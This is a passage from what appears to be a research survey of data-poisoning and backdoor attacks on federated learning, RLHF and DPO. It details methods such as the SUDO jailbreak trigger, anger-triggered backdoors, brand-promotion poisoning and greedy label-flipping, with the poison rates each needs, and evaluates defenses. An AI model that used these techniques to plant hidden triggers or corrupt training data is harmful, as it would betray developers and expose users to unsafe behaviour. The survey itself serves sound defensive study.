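| Norm clipping, tight limit (0.1) | 46.10% | 95.71% |
| Median | 46.79% | 98.45% |
| Trimmed mean, one value off each end | 94.20% | 98.61% |
| Trimmed mean, two values off each end | 52.91% | 98.52% |
| Multi-Krum | 9.18% | 97.09% |
| Multi-Krum against an adapted attack | 70.60% | 97.11% |

Only Multi-Krum came close to stopping the attack. Trimming one value off each end did nothing, which makes sense when two of the five clients are malicious. Trimming two off each end leaves only the median, so that row should match the median row. They differ by six points, which gives a rough idea of how much these results vary by chance.

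Multi-Krum also had help that a real server wouldn't get, because Ye and colleagues gave it the correct number of malicious clients (two) and had it keep exactly three updates. A small change to the attack still defeated it. The malicious client first trained an honest encoder, then kept its poisoned encoder within a distance of 0.01 from the honest one. This made the poisoned update look much like an honest one, and the attack's success rate rose from 9.18% to 70.60%.

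Qin and colleagues had already seen Multi-Krum fail without any such adaptation. In their CIFAR-10 tests with ordinary federated averaging, it kept seven updates per round and didn't stop the cartoon trigger. Krum reduced the attack, but it kept only one client's update per round, which badly hurt accuracy. Simple-Tuning, the reset that had worked against older attacks, left BapFL at 88.65%, as expected if the backdoor is in the encoder.

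### Triggers that ordinary training reinforces

BapFL used a fixed grid pattern as its trigger. In *Lurking in the shadows*, Lyu, Han and colleagues (2024) also let the attacker design the trigger. Their attack, PFedBA, addresses a model's tendency to forget a backdoor when it trains on clean data. The model forgets because the backdoor is unrelated to its normal task.

Training moves a model's parameters in a direction given by the gradient of its loss $L$. PFedBA chooses the trigger's pixels $\delta$ so that learning the backdoor moves the parameters in nearly the same direction as learning the normal task:

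$$\min_{\delta}\ \sum_{(x,y)}\big\lVert \nabla_\theta L(x_\delta,\,y^*) - \nabla_\theta L(x,\,y)\big\rVert_2$$

$x_\delta$ is image $x$ with the trigger added, $y$ is the correct label and $y^*$ is the attacker's label. If the two gradients match closely, an honest client that personalizes its model on clean images also strengthens the backdoor. The attacker's update then also resembles an honest one, so the server has trouble filtering it out.

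The tests covered ten personalization methods on four datasets (three of images and one of network traffic), with 100 clients, 10 of them malicious. PFedBA succeeded more than 80% of the time in every combination. On Fashion-MNIST with FedRep, it succeeded 93.3% of the time, compared with 37.9% for the best older attack. With both local fine-tuning and Multi-Krum, it succeeded 98.1% of the time, compared with 25.6% for the best older attack.

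The trigger in the Fashion-MNIST tests was a conspicuous 10-by-10 patch in the middle of a 28-by-28 image, covering about an eighth of the picture. The attacker was also stronger than in the 2023 tests by Qin and colleagues, with ten malicious clients instead of one. On CIFAR-10 with FedRep, even the simplest attack that Lyu and colleagues tried reached 59.8%, whereas every attack in the 2023 tests stayed below 20%. The triggers differed, but the additional malicious clients probably explain much of the gap, and some of the early optimism about personalization came from testing it against a weak attacker.

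These image experiments are now mostly of historical interest, though the work continues. *DCInject* (Birhan, Wesego and colleagues, 2026) replaced the visible patch with a change to the image's frequency components, including the one that sets its overall brightness. With 10 malicious clients out of 100, this attack succeeded 96.83% of the time on CIFAR-10 under FedBN, compared with 94.91% for the plain patch of the older BadNet attack. Ye and colleagues had already found that FedBN gave negligible protection. The new trigger has a larger advantage when a defender later tries to remove the backdoor. After 20 rounds of the removal method I-BAU on one network, DCInject still worked 90.30% of the time and BadNet 58.56%. On a second network, BadNet fell to 9.52%, while the two versions of DCInject still worked 66.38% and 88.76% of the time.

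*BDPFL* (2025) proposes a defense for personalized systems based on distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another. *ByzFL* (2025), a software framework for testing aggregation rules such as Multi-Krum, includes a step that makes honest updates more alike before the rule compares them. This helps if honest clients differ by accident, but if they differ because they want different things, it would blur those differences.

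### Malicious clients and language models

In federated training of language models, clients usually send LoRA adapters, which are much smaller than a full model. *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (2024) showed that a malicious client can attack this process just by training on unsafe examples, which can be generated automatically. The resulting update is hard for the server to tell from an honest one.

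Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-FedLLM*, measured how malicious clients affect the safety of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. A judge model scored its safety at 75.77 out of 100 when all clients were honest and 20.77 when 20% were malicious. At 30%, the score was 14.81 with no defense, 11.35 with a trimmed mean and 20.58 with Multi-Krum. The model's general usefulness didn't drop, so a developer who tracked only that would have missed the decline in safety.

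The paper's own defense did much better. It uses a simple classifier, trained before federated training begins on first-layer LoRA updates from honest and malicious clients. During federated training, the server gives less weight to updates that the classifier flags as suspicious. The best version restored the safety score to 77.12 when 30% of clients were malicious.

This is good evidence that updates contain more information than Multi-Krum uses. But it relies on labeled examples of malicious updates, which are easy to produce when "malicious" means trained on harmful instructions. The repair proposed in the 2024 work, fine-tuning the finished model on safe examples, also needs labeled data. Neither approach has an obvious equivalent for preferences, because the server has no agreed set of correct tastes to train on.

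An attacker can also target one topic rather than safety in general. In a test from *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025), ten clients sent LoRA updates in each round, and the malicious ones trained on refusals to discuss a chosen topic. With 10% of clients malicious, the shared model refused 58.75% of requests on that topic. It refused 66.25% when the attacker manipulated the update directly rather than only the training data.

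### Federated RLHF

In federated RLHF, clients contribute their preferences without sharing the conversations behind them. *Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a version called FedBis. Each client asks a language model its everyday questions, receives two answers to each, and chooses the better one. It uses these choices to train a selector, a small model that predicts which of two answers to a prompt the client would prefer. The server combines the selectors by federated averaging, uses the combined selector to label pairs of answers to its own prompts, and trains the assistant on those labels with DPO. A poisoned selector could therefore mislabel the entire dataset that trains the assistant.

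The extended version, FedBiscuit, sorts clients into equal-sized groups with similar preferences, trains one selector per group, and labels each pair by majority vote of the selectors. This makes it harder for the assistant to exploit one selector's mistakes, but it may make things easier for an attacker. Suppose 99 clients are split into three groups of 33, and controlling a selector takes a majority of its group. An attacker could then win the vote with 17 fake clients in each of two groups, or 34 in total, compared with 50 if everyone trained one selector together. The server forms the groups from losses that the clients report, so a fake client could lie to get into the group it wants. These figures are arithmetic, not experimental results, and the majority assumption is a simplification because each selector is trained by averaging clients' parameters, which isn't quite the same as voting.

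In *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), groups of users score the assistant's answers locally, and the server combines the scores by a rule that can range from taking the lowest score to taking the highest. One hostile group could block any answer by scoring it low if the server takes the lowest score, or promote any answer by scoring it high if the server takes the highest. The method also adjusts each group's weight in inverse proportion to how well the system has served it so far, so a group could gain influence by pretending to be dissatisfied.

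*Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) combines federated averaging with local fine-tuning. The shared reward model learns what distinguishes two answers, such as whether one is simpler, and each client then trains its own copy to favor one side of that difference. With four equal groups of simulated clients, the shared model was right only 50.40% of the time, but ten steps of local training raised this to 93.45%. When two groups had 15 clients each and the other two had 5, accuracy stayed near 62% after the same ten steps. Doubling the shared training to 400 rounds raised accuracy after ten steps to 90.55%.

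That experiment had no attacker, but someone with enough fake clients could create the imbalance on purpose and slow down everyone else's personalization. To correct the imbalance, Kim and colleagues propose giving each group equal weight regardless of its size. This would double the influence of a group with 5 of the 40 clients, from an eighth to a quarter, even if those clients were fake.

*FedDetox* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a poisoning test of federated preference training. Ten clients trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, with federated DPO. About 40% of the roughly 16,000 prompts were harmful, and the poisoned data included comparisons with flipped labels. Afterwards, an automated method for bypassing safety training succeeded in 77.0% of attempts.

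Zhu and colleagues studied clients who unknowingly have unsafe material on their devices. Nobody planted a trigger or aimed for a particular result, and all clients shared one model. Their defense also assumes honest clients. It uses a small classifier on each device to find unsafe prompts and turn them into training examples in which a refusal is the preferred response, but a malicious client could switch the classifier off.

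No published experiment appears to have combined malicious clients, a hidden trigger, preference data and a personalized model, so the claim that attacks like BapFL would work against federated reward models is an inference. It is plausible because a shared encoder with personal layers on top has the same structure whether it outputs a label or a score. But the image attacks altered pixels by tiny amounts or covered part of a picture, and text has no direct counterpart to either. The local training data would also differ, since honest clients' preferences often conflict, unlike their labels for photographs.

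That last difference probably hurts the defender more than the attacker. Jiang, Liu and Sarkar (2026), in *Why Distributed LLM Post-Training and Decentralized Alignment Are Now Essential*, note that Krum and the median rely on honest updates resembling each other. In their example, a community that sincerely distrusts medical institutions could send the same updates as an attacker spreading medical misinformation, and they write that "no existing method handles this." They suggest comparing updates with those of a few trusted clients, or checking them against prompts with known safe answers, but acknowledge that neither solves the underlying problem.

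Jiang and colleagues expect federated systems to fail more gracefully than centralized ones because a malicious client can influence only its own contribution. BapFL is a strong counterexample, since two clients' contributions to a shared encoder changed how the other 48 clients' personal models behaved. Jiang and colleagues also propose a benchmark that would help settle the question. It makes perhaps 10% of the clients malicious and scores the system only on how well it serves the honest ones.

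## A malicious annotator who plants a backdoor through RLHF

Unlike a malicious client in federated learning, an annotator who helps train a chat assistant can only write prompts and choose between answers. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) showed that this can be enough to plant a backdoor that switches off the assistant's safety training. The trigger was the word SUDO, after the Unix command that gives a user full control of a computer.

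The attack assumes that each annotator both writes a prompt and judges the two answers to it, as in a dataset that Anthropic published in 2022. The malicious annotator writes a harmful request, adds the trigger at the end, and marks the more harmful answer as the better one. With enough of these records, a reward model should learn one rule for ordinary prompts and the opposite rule for prompts with the trigger $t$:

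$$r_\phi(x,\,y_{\text{safe}}) > r_\phi(x,\,y_{\text{harmful}}) \qquad\text{but}\qquad r_\phi(x+t,\,y_{\text{safe}}) < r_\phi(x+t,\,y_{\text{harmful}})$$

Earlier backdoors in language models served narrow purposes, such as producing negative remarks about one company. Rando and Tramèr wanted a universal backdoor that would make a model comply with any harmful request, even on topics the attacker never wrote about.

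### Corrupting the reward model

To simulate the malicious annotator, Rando and Tramèr took about 42,500 comparisons from Anthropic's harmlessness data, added the trigger to a random subset and flipped its labels. They trained reward models based on the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2, an open model from Meta. Accuracy is the share of about 2,200 test comparisons in which the reward model gives the higher score to the answer the original annotator preferred.

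| Poisoned share | Poisoned comparisons | 7B, no trigger | 7B, trigger | 13B, no trigger | 13B, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 212 | 74.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| 1% | about 425 | 74.6% | 42.3% | 75.8% | 42.0% |
| 3% | about 1,280 | 74.1% | 38.2% | 76.4% | 29.5% |
| 5% | about 2,130 | 74.4% | 28.2% | 77.0% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 4,253 | 74.1% | 27.2% | 75.2% | 28.4% |

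With 212 poisoned comparisons, the trigger already makes both reward models score the harmful answer higher more than half the time. Reversing every verdict would lower the 7B model's accuracy from about 74% to 26%, so the reversal is nearly complete when 5% of comparisons are poisoned, and doubling that share adds little. Accuracy without the trigger hardly changes, so a developer who tests only on ordinary comparisons would miss the backdoor.

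The attacker doesn't need to choose the records carefully. At 0.5% poison, choosing the conversations with the largest gap between the safe and harmful answers worked less well than choosing at random, and left the 7B model's accuracy at 49.1%. Six other triggers, one of them a single character, worked about as well as SUDO.

### Why the chat model is harder to corrupt

Rando and Tramèr then used the poisoned 7B reward models to train 7B and 13B chat models with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF. They gave each chat model 224 unseen prompts, with and without the trigger, and scored the answers with a clean reward model. At both sizes, the backdoor appeared only when the poisoned share reached 5%, ten times the share that was enough to corrupt the reward model.

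One reason is that the attacker no longer controls the answers during reinforcement learning. Every poisoned record used to train the reward model contains a harmful answer labeled as the better one. In reinforcement learning, the assistant writes its own answers, and the reward model can reward a harmful one only if the assistant produces it, which an assistant that has already learned to refuse rarely does.

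The trigger is also rare. With 0.5% poison, one training prompt in 200 contains it, while the other 199 teach the assistant to be harmless. Even this rate depends on the developer using the same prompts to train the reward model and the assistant, as Rando and Tramèr assume. If the prompts differ, as they did for InstructGPT, the trigger might never come up in the assistant's training, and the flaw in the reward model would have no effect on the assistant. Rando and Tramèr also suggest that because RLHF has to cope with annotators who honestly disagree, it may be better able to tolerate dishonest labels.

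An attacker can succeed by poisoning 3% of the data in two situations. The first is when the developer runs PPO over the prompts twice. The backdoor then appears, though it is weaker than with 5% and a single pass. Training includes more triggered prompts (about 2,550 against 2,130), but the reward model is less thoroughly reversed. The second is when the attacker poisons only prompts about one topic. Rando and Tramèr did this with murder, and the backdoor had limited effect on other subjects.

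"Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback" describes poisoning 5% of the annotations as probably impractical, but that depends on the size of the workforce. In a team of 40 who share the work equally, about the size of the team behind InstructGPT, one dishonest contractor could corrupt the reward model with a fifth of their work (0.5% of the total), while corrupting the chat model would take all the work of two (5%).

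The resulting chat models were also crude. In samples that Rando and Tramèr published, both models trained with 10% poison answered several harmful requests with only an ellipsis when the trigger was absent. The clean reward model can score that as harmless, but users would notice. *bi-GRPO* (2025), which proposes a rival attack, compared four backdoored models by how useful their harmful answers were. Human judges never picked the RLHF-poisoned model as the best, and GPT-4 picked it 1% of the time.

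### Promoting a brand without a trigger

Some attackers want to promote or disparage something rather than unlock harmful answers. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to make a model mention a chosen entity, such as Coca Cola, Pfizer or refugees, in a favorable or unfavorable light. The attack used no trigger, so it targeted every user.

They had Google's PaLM 2 model rewrite good answers to include the name, which kept the poisoned answers close to the originals. They then added 3,500 poisoned comparisons to 349,000 from Reddit, and 2,000 to Anthropic's 44,000 comparisons about helpfulness. Some of the poisoned comparisons compared a promotional answer with an ordinary bad one. Others taught the reward model to reject mentions in the wrong tone.

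On the Anthropic data, a clean reward model scored the promotional answer higher than the annotators' favorite 22% of the time. The poisoned reward models did so 88% of the time, even though no training record compared these two kinds of answer. Their accuracy on ordinary comparisons stayed at 71.8%.

Baumgärtner and colleagues trained the language model with best-of-N, a simpler method than PPO. The language model writes 32 answers to each prompt, the reward model picks the best, and the developer fine-tunes the language model on the chosen answers. They repeated this three times and counted an attack as successful if the desired mentions kept rising and reached at least 10% of answers. By that standard, 18 of 24 attacks succeeded. Ten of the 12 favorable campaigns got the name into at least 95% of answers, which is far too many for a discreet advertisement. Unfavorable campaigns were harder,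 and five of them ended with the desired mentions in 3% of answers or less.

Best-of-N also makes the problem of rare answers measurable. The attack succeeded whenever the model produced the desired mention in more than 5.3% of its answers before the reward model was involved. At that rate, a batch of 32 independent answers has an 82% chance of containing at least one mention for the reward model to pick, compared with 3% at a rate of 0.1%.

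The model had learned to make these mentions during supervised fine-tuning, the imitation step at the start of RLHF, because Baumgärtner and colleagues had also put the promotional answers in the fine-tuning data. When they used a clean reward model to select among the poisoned model's answers, few of the selected answers were promotional unless most of the candidates were. They therefore recommend using different sources for the supervised fine-tuning data and the reward model data, or using a trusted source for the latter.

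This advice is sensible, but they tested it only in simulation and never trained a model on the clean reward model's choices. A clean reward model also isn't always neutral. The one trained on Reddit data preferred the promotional answers to Reddit users' favorites 65% of the time, perhaps because PaLM 2's answers are more polished.

### Poison in one stage or both

Rando and Tramèr also included their poisoned conversations in supervised fine-tuning. They write in a footnote, without figures, that the attack works even if the fine-tuning data is clean. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, got a different result when they poisoned the stages separately. They used newer models (Llama-3 8B and three sizes of Qwen3 from 1.7B to 8B) and the same Anthropic harmlessness data for the reward model and PPO.

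| Supervised data | Comparisons | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | Clean | Almost no harmful compliance |
| Clean | Poisoned, up to 5% | Almost no harmful compliance |
| Poisoned | Poisoned, 5% | Backdoor works in the larger models, but not in Qwen3 1.7B |

In the tests on Llama-3 8B, the trigger made answers more harmful only when both the supervised data and the comparisons contained poison. When 5% of the comparisons were poisoned, it was enough to corrupt 0.5% of the 4,500 refusals in the supervised data, or about 22 examples.

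These results fit the rare-answer explanation. The supervised poison gets the assistant to produce harmful answers after the trigger, and the poisoned reward model then keeps PPO from training them away. With clean supervised data, thousands of refusals leave the reward model with almost nothing harmful to reward. The models that Rando and Tramèr started from had learned from Anthropic's conversations instead, and may have refused less firmly. That could explain the disagreement over the footnote, although nobody has tested it directly.

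Sanderson and colleagues also found that supervised fine-tuning alone can plant a backdoor that works on unseen prompts. In their 2026 experiments, poisoning 2% of the refusals (90 examples) was enough for the model to comply with more than 90% of unseen harmful requests that contained the trigger. Rando and Tramèr had earlier found that supervised fine-tuning with 5% or 10% poison did not generalize this way, and they credited reinforcement learning with that ability. Reinforcement learning could plausibly help because a reward model scores whatever the assistant writes, while imitation teaches particular answers to particular prompts. But the earlier failure probably had more to do with the data than with supervised fine-tuning, since the two answers in Anthropic's comparisons often differ only slightly, whereas Sanderson and colleagues' poisoned examples replaced a plain refusal with full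 compliance.

The 2026 results support keeping data sources separate. When different attackers poisoned the supervised data and the comparisons with different triggers, neither trigger had much effect after PPO. For the attack to work, one attacker would have to poison both datasets, or two would have to agree on a trigger. That is easiest when the same people write example answers and rank the model's answers, and OpenAI used contractors for both jobs. A stage of clean preference training between supervised fine-tuning and PPO also suppressed the supervised backdoor so well that a poisoned reward model couldn't restore it.

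### Attacks that need less poison

In *GREAT*, Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025) report success with PPO at a 1% poisoning rate, well below the 5% threshold. They also poisoned both the supervised data and the comparisons. With SUDO as the trigger, Gemma-2B and Llama-3.2-3B gave harmful answers to about 62% of violent requests.

The trigger doesn't account for all of that. The same models gave harmful answers to 42% and 44% of violent requests that came with an angry remark instead of SUDO, although their training had never linked anger to harmful answers. The models were not very safe to begin with, and SUDO seems to have raised the rate of harmful answers by only about 20 percentage points.

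Dutta and colleagues' attack uses anger as the trigger. They generated thousands of angry remarks, grouped them by similarity and used the most typical remark from each group. With 1% of the data poisoned, the backdoor produced harmful answers to 57% and 66% of violent requests that included angry remarks not found in the training data. The gain over the SUDO models is 15 to 22 points, but a furious user who has never heard of the attack could set off this backdoor.

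Reinforcement learning can be poisoned even when it uses no human judgments. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) attacked a kind of training in which a program checks whether the assistant has solved a math, science or coding problem. Sanderson and colleagues regard such training as essentially immune to preference poisoning because it uses no preference labels, but Guo and colleagues poisoned only the prompts. Each poisoned prompt combines a problem with a harmful request so that an assistant that refuses never gets to the problem. The checker therefore rewards only answers that comply.

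They also addressed the shortage of harmful answers by testing candidate prompts on other open models and keeping those whose outcomes varied most between attempts, so that the assistant would sometimes comply and earn the reward. Two hundred such prompts, about 2% of the data, raised the share of harmful answers after the trigger from 9.0% to 75.7% on Llama-3 8B and from 10.1% to 64.3% on Qwen2.5-14B when the task was math. The same 200 were enough for training sets of 8,000 to 13,000 problems, and *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports a similar pattern in pretraining for models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

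### Whether larger models resist better

Rando and Tramèr saw no clear difference between 7B and 13B models. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) compared 22 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters in eight scenarios. In four, the attacker poisoned 3% of Anthropic's comparisons to insert a name or topic (Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration) into answers. In the other four, the attacker poisoned 5% of the UltraFeedback dataset to make answers less helpful, truthful, honest or obedient to instructions. The supervised data stayed clean, and the trigger was usually a short everyday question.

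The main tests used DPO, which skips the stage where Rando and Tramèr's attack struggled. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) cites research in which 0.5% poisoned data was enough to cause harmful behavior under DPO. The table shows the smallest and largest model in each family that Fu and colleagues tested at more than one size. The figures are averages over four scenarios. Mentions are measured in percentage points, and quality in points on a reward model's scale.

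| Family | Sizes | Rise in mentions | Drop in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.5B and 32B | 8.0 and 54.0 | 16.3 and 33.5 |
| Qwen-1.5 | 4B and 14B | 36.8 and 81.9 | 24.5 and 28.7 |
| OLMo | 1B and 7B | 9.7 and 15.0 | 13.1 and 17.3 |
| Llama-2 | 7B and 13B | 66.9 and 12.0 | 20.2 and 24.0 |
| Gemma-2 | 2B and 9B | 10.6 and 8.9 | 20.1 and 24.9 |
| Yi-1.5 | 6B and 9B | 2.3 and 0.7 | 24.1 and 26.9 |

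Fu and colleagues describe the effect of model size as mixed. That is right for mentions, where the larger model was more vulnerable in three families and less vulnerable in the other three. But quality dropped more for the larger model in all six, possibly because better models have more quality to lose. *DPOison-VL* (2026) tested models that also process images and found no consistent trend with size either. Qwen3-VL-2B was easier to attack on one task and Qwen3-VL-8B on another.

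A low score in these tests doesn't prove that a model is safe, because the score depends on the trigger and the target. On Llama-3 8B, the everyday question raised mentions of Tesla by 5.6 points, while SUDO raised them by 96.6. The same question raised mentions of Trump by 86.1 points.

Fu and colleagues also varied the amount of poison. For Tesla on Llama-3 8B, they fitted the formula $\log f = 143.37\,r - 7.41$, where $f$ is the frequency of mentions and $r$ is the poisoned share. Each additional percentage point of poison therefore multiplies mentions by about four. At 1% poison, the formula predicts that the model would mention Tesla in only about 0.25% of its answers, which casts doubt on their conclusion that even minimal poison can substantially change a model. The fits are also rough. The one for Qwen-1.5-14B predicts a frequency of about 6% at 3% poison, while the main test found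 a rise of 65 percentage points.

In another experiment, Fu and colleagues used the year as the trigger. They poisoned prompts that gave the year as 2024 or 2025 and left those with 2022 or 2023 clean. The models also gave much less helpful answers when the prompt gave the year as 2026 or 2027, so triggers that appear nowhere in the training data can activate a backdoor.

Even under DPO, a model can learn to prefer an answer without fully learning to write it. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes two models trained with 10% poison to criticize AI whenever the subject came up. They learned to prefer the attacker's answers in the poisoned training pairs, but that preference only partly carried over to their responses to new prompts.

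Rando and Tramèr called for tests on larger models and higher-quality data. The largest model in these later experiments has 32 billion parameters, and most of the preference experiments still use the comparisons Anthropic released in 2022.

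## Flipping a few labels in a preference dataset

The annotator in Rando and Tramèr's attack also wrote prompts, which is how the trigger got into the data. Many annotators just pick the better of two answers to a prompt they are given, so a dishonest one can only swap the winner and the loser. Wu and colleagues point out that an attacker can get this access by signing up on a crowdsourcing site such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, joining an outsourcing firm, or paying people who already do the work.

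### What one flip does to training

In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) worked out how flipping a preference label affects DPO for log-linear models, a simplified class. Such a model represents each prompt $x$ and answer $y$ with a fixed list of numbers, the features $\psi(x,y)$, and learns only a list of weights $\theta$. It gives each answer a probability proportional to $\exp(\theta\cdot\psi(x,y))$. The features could come from a language model whose parameters stay frozen.

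Let $v=\psi(x,y_w)-\psi(x,y_l)$ be the feature difference between the winner and the loser. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio of the two answers' probabilities, so the sums that normalize them cancel. One record then contributes

$$\ell(\theta)=-\log\sigma(z),\qquad z=\beta(\theta\cdot v-b)$$

where $b$ is the same log-ratio under the reference model and never changes. The gradient of this loss is

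$$\nabla\ell=-\beta\,(1-\sigma(z))\,v$$

Swapping the labels turns $v$ into $-v$ and $b$ into $-b$, so $z$ becomes $-z$. Since $\sigma(-z)=1-\sigma(z)$, the flipped record has the gradient $\beta\,\sigma(z)\,v$. The difference between the two is

$$\beta\,\sigma(z)\,v+\beta\,(1-\sigma(z))\,v=\beta v$$

and $\theta$ has dropped out. The weights on the honest and the flipped record always sum to one, so the shift stays the same throughout training.

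The shift is large when the two answers have very different features and close to zero when they are nearly identical.

The reward-model stage of RLHF has the same property if the reward is linear in the features. A full language model doesn't, because the shift is $\beta$ times the difference between the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities, and that difference changes as the model learns.

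### Choosing which labels to flip

Suppose the attacker wants training to end at some target weights $\theta^\dagger$. Training settles where the gradients of all the records, plus a small regularization term, add up to zero. On clean data, the total at $\theta^\dagger$ is some other vector, $g^\dagger$. The attacker needs a set of flips $F$ that cancels it:

$$\sum_{i\in F}\beta v_i=-g^\dagger$$

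This is like picking numbers from a list so that they add up to a given total, except that the numbers are vectors. Finding the smallest such set is NP-hard in general, so Yang and colleagues developed two shortcuts. The faster one, the Binary Matching Pursuit Attack (BMP-A), is greedy:

1. Start with $-g^\dagger$ as the remainder.
2. Find the unflipped pair whose shift lines up best with the remainder, and flip it.
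3. Subtract that shift from the remainder.
4. Repeat until the remainder is negligible or the budget runs out.

The published rule ignores the sign when it measures how well a shift lines up with the remainder, so it can choose a shift that points the wrong way and makes the remainder longer. An attacker who accounts for the sign might do better. The other shortcut uses lattice methods to search for the smallest set of flips, but it becomes slow as the number of pairs grows.

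The same geometry limits the attacker. No feature list is longer than 1, so each flip shifts the gradient by at most $2\beta$, and the attack takes at least $\lVert g^\dagger\rVert/2\beta$ flips. Twenty-five equal shifts in the same direction move the gradient 25 times as far as one, but 25 at right angles to one another move it only five times as far. Comparisons that all differ in the same quality, such as length, would therefore be easier to exploit than comparisons that differ in many ways. Yang and colleagues used this geometry to derive certificates that rule out every attack with $K$ flips on a given target.

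Their tests on real data were small. One used 50 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), a dataset drawn from Reddit. They chose seven pairs to flip, computed the target those flips would produce, and ran both methods to recover the flips. Both found exactly the right seven, BMP-A in about 0.14 milliseconds and the lattice method in 0.69 seconds. This confirms that the search works when a small solution exists, which the set-up guaranteed, but the test didn't measure how many flips a real attacker's target would take.

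### Trimming the most dangerous pairs

In October 2026, Yang and colleagues used the same result to build a defense. Flipping a label reverses $v$ but doesn't change its length, so the score $s=\beta\lVert v\rVert$ stays the same. Their defense, Trim-K, assumes that the attacker flipped at most $K$ labels. It deletes the $K$ pairs with the highest scores and runs ordinary DPO on the rest. It doesn't try to find the false labels. It also ignores which answer won, so it doesn't single out people with unusual opinions.

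Soft-Trim-K keeps those pairs but gives them less weight. The pair ranked $r$ gets weight $\exp(-(K+1-r)/\tau)$. In the main experiments, $K$ was 48,000 and $\tau$ was 20,000, so the most dangerous pair kept 9% of its weight, the pair halfway down the list kept about 30%, and the last pair kept nearly all of it.

A small example shows what trimming gains and what it costs. A dataset has 100 pairs, and $\beta$ is 0.1. Five pairs have a feature difference of length 1, and the other 95 have a difference of length 0.2. The attacker can flip five labels, and the defender sets $K$ to 5. If the attacker flips the five long pairs and their shifts all point the same way, the average gradient moves by

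$$\frac{5\times 0.1}{100}=0.005$$

Trim-K deletes those five pairs. The attacker now has only short pairs to flip, and can move the average by at most

$$\frac{5\times 0.02}{95}\approx 0.00105$$

That is about a fifth of the original damage. But the deleted pairs may have been honest, and training without them also moves the average gradient. Yang and colleagues give a closed-form bound on both effects together. Write $s_{(j)}$ for the $j$-th highest score, $\delta$ for the highest score that survives trimming, and $N$ for the number of pairs:

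$$\frac{K\delta+\sum_{j=1}^{K}s_{(j)}}{N}+\frac{K\delta}{N-K}$$

The first term covers the lost data and the second covers the surviving flips. In the example, the total is 0.006 + 0.00105, or about 0.007, which is worse than the 0.005 with no defense.

The problem in the example occurs with any dataset. Without a defense, the worst possible shift is at most the sum of the $K$ highest scores divided by $N$. The bound for trimming is this quantity plus more, so it can never be used to prove that trimming helps. The closed-form bound for Soft-Trim-K has the same problem.

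A tighter version of the theorem uses the actual effect of the lost data, which could be much smaller. In the example, trimming would reduce the worst case if that effect were below about 0.0039. But calculating that effect requires the clean labels, which the defender doesn't have. The theorem guarantees a limit on the damage from any attack within the budget. It doesn't rank methods, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, so experiments are needed to show whether trimming beats doing nothing.

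### Random errors and chosen flips

Yang and colleagues trained log-linear models on 160,000 SHP pairs and flipped 30% of the labels, which they call a stress test rather than an estimate of real attacks. They chose the 48,000 labels to flip in three ways: at random, by highest score, and with BMP-A. The BMP-A target was as far from the reference model as the cleanly trained model was, but in the opposite direction.

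The table gives the KL divergence between each resulting model and the one trained on clean data, measured over 100 candidate answers to each of 5,000 prompts. A divergence of zero would mean no difference between the two models on those answers. The penalty is a regularization term that keeps the weights close to the reference model's.

| Training method | Random flips | Highest scores | BMP-A |
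|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Penalty alone | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Loss corrected for random noise | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| WDPO, built for shifts in the data | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

BMP-A did seven times as much damage to ordinary DPO as the same number of random label flips, which mostly weaken the honest preferences.

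The noise-corrected loss shows how badly a defense against one can fail against the other. It assumes that every label has the same chance $\epsilon$ of being wrong, and replaces the loss with

$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)\,\ell(z)-\epsilon\,\ell(-z)}{1-2\epsilon}$$

On average, this correction cancels random errors, and it had the best result in the first column. But by the algebra above, a single flip under this loss has an effect of $\beta v/(1-2\epsilon)$. With $\epsilon$ at 0.3, every flip counts 2.5 times as much as before. This restores a signal weakened by random errors, but it also amplifies flips chosen by an attacker. Against BMP-A, the correction was the worst method in the table.

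Trim-K did very well against the attack on the highest scores, but that attack flips exactly the pairs that Trim-K deletes. The remaining divergence of 0.018 comes from losing the data, since Trim-K has the same divergence when it deletes 48,000 pairs from an unattacked dataset.

BMP-A chooses flips by direction as well as size. Trim-K removed only 20,232 of the 48,000 flipped pairs, along with 27,768 unflipped ones. The share of false labels fell only from 30% to 25%, and the trained model ended up further from the clean model than it did with no defense.

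The penalty accounted for most of the improvement, lowering the divergence from 0.289 to 0.130. Trimming then lowered it to 0.118. The penalty also causes a divergence of 0.069 on clean data. WDPO did best against BMP-A, but its divergence stayed near 0.1 in every test, including 0.096 on clean data. These methods resist the attack largely by learning less from all users' feedback.

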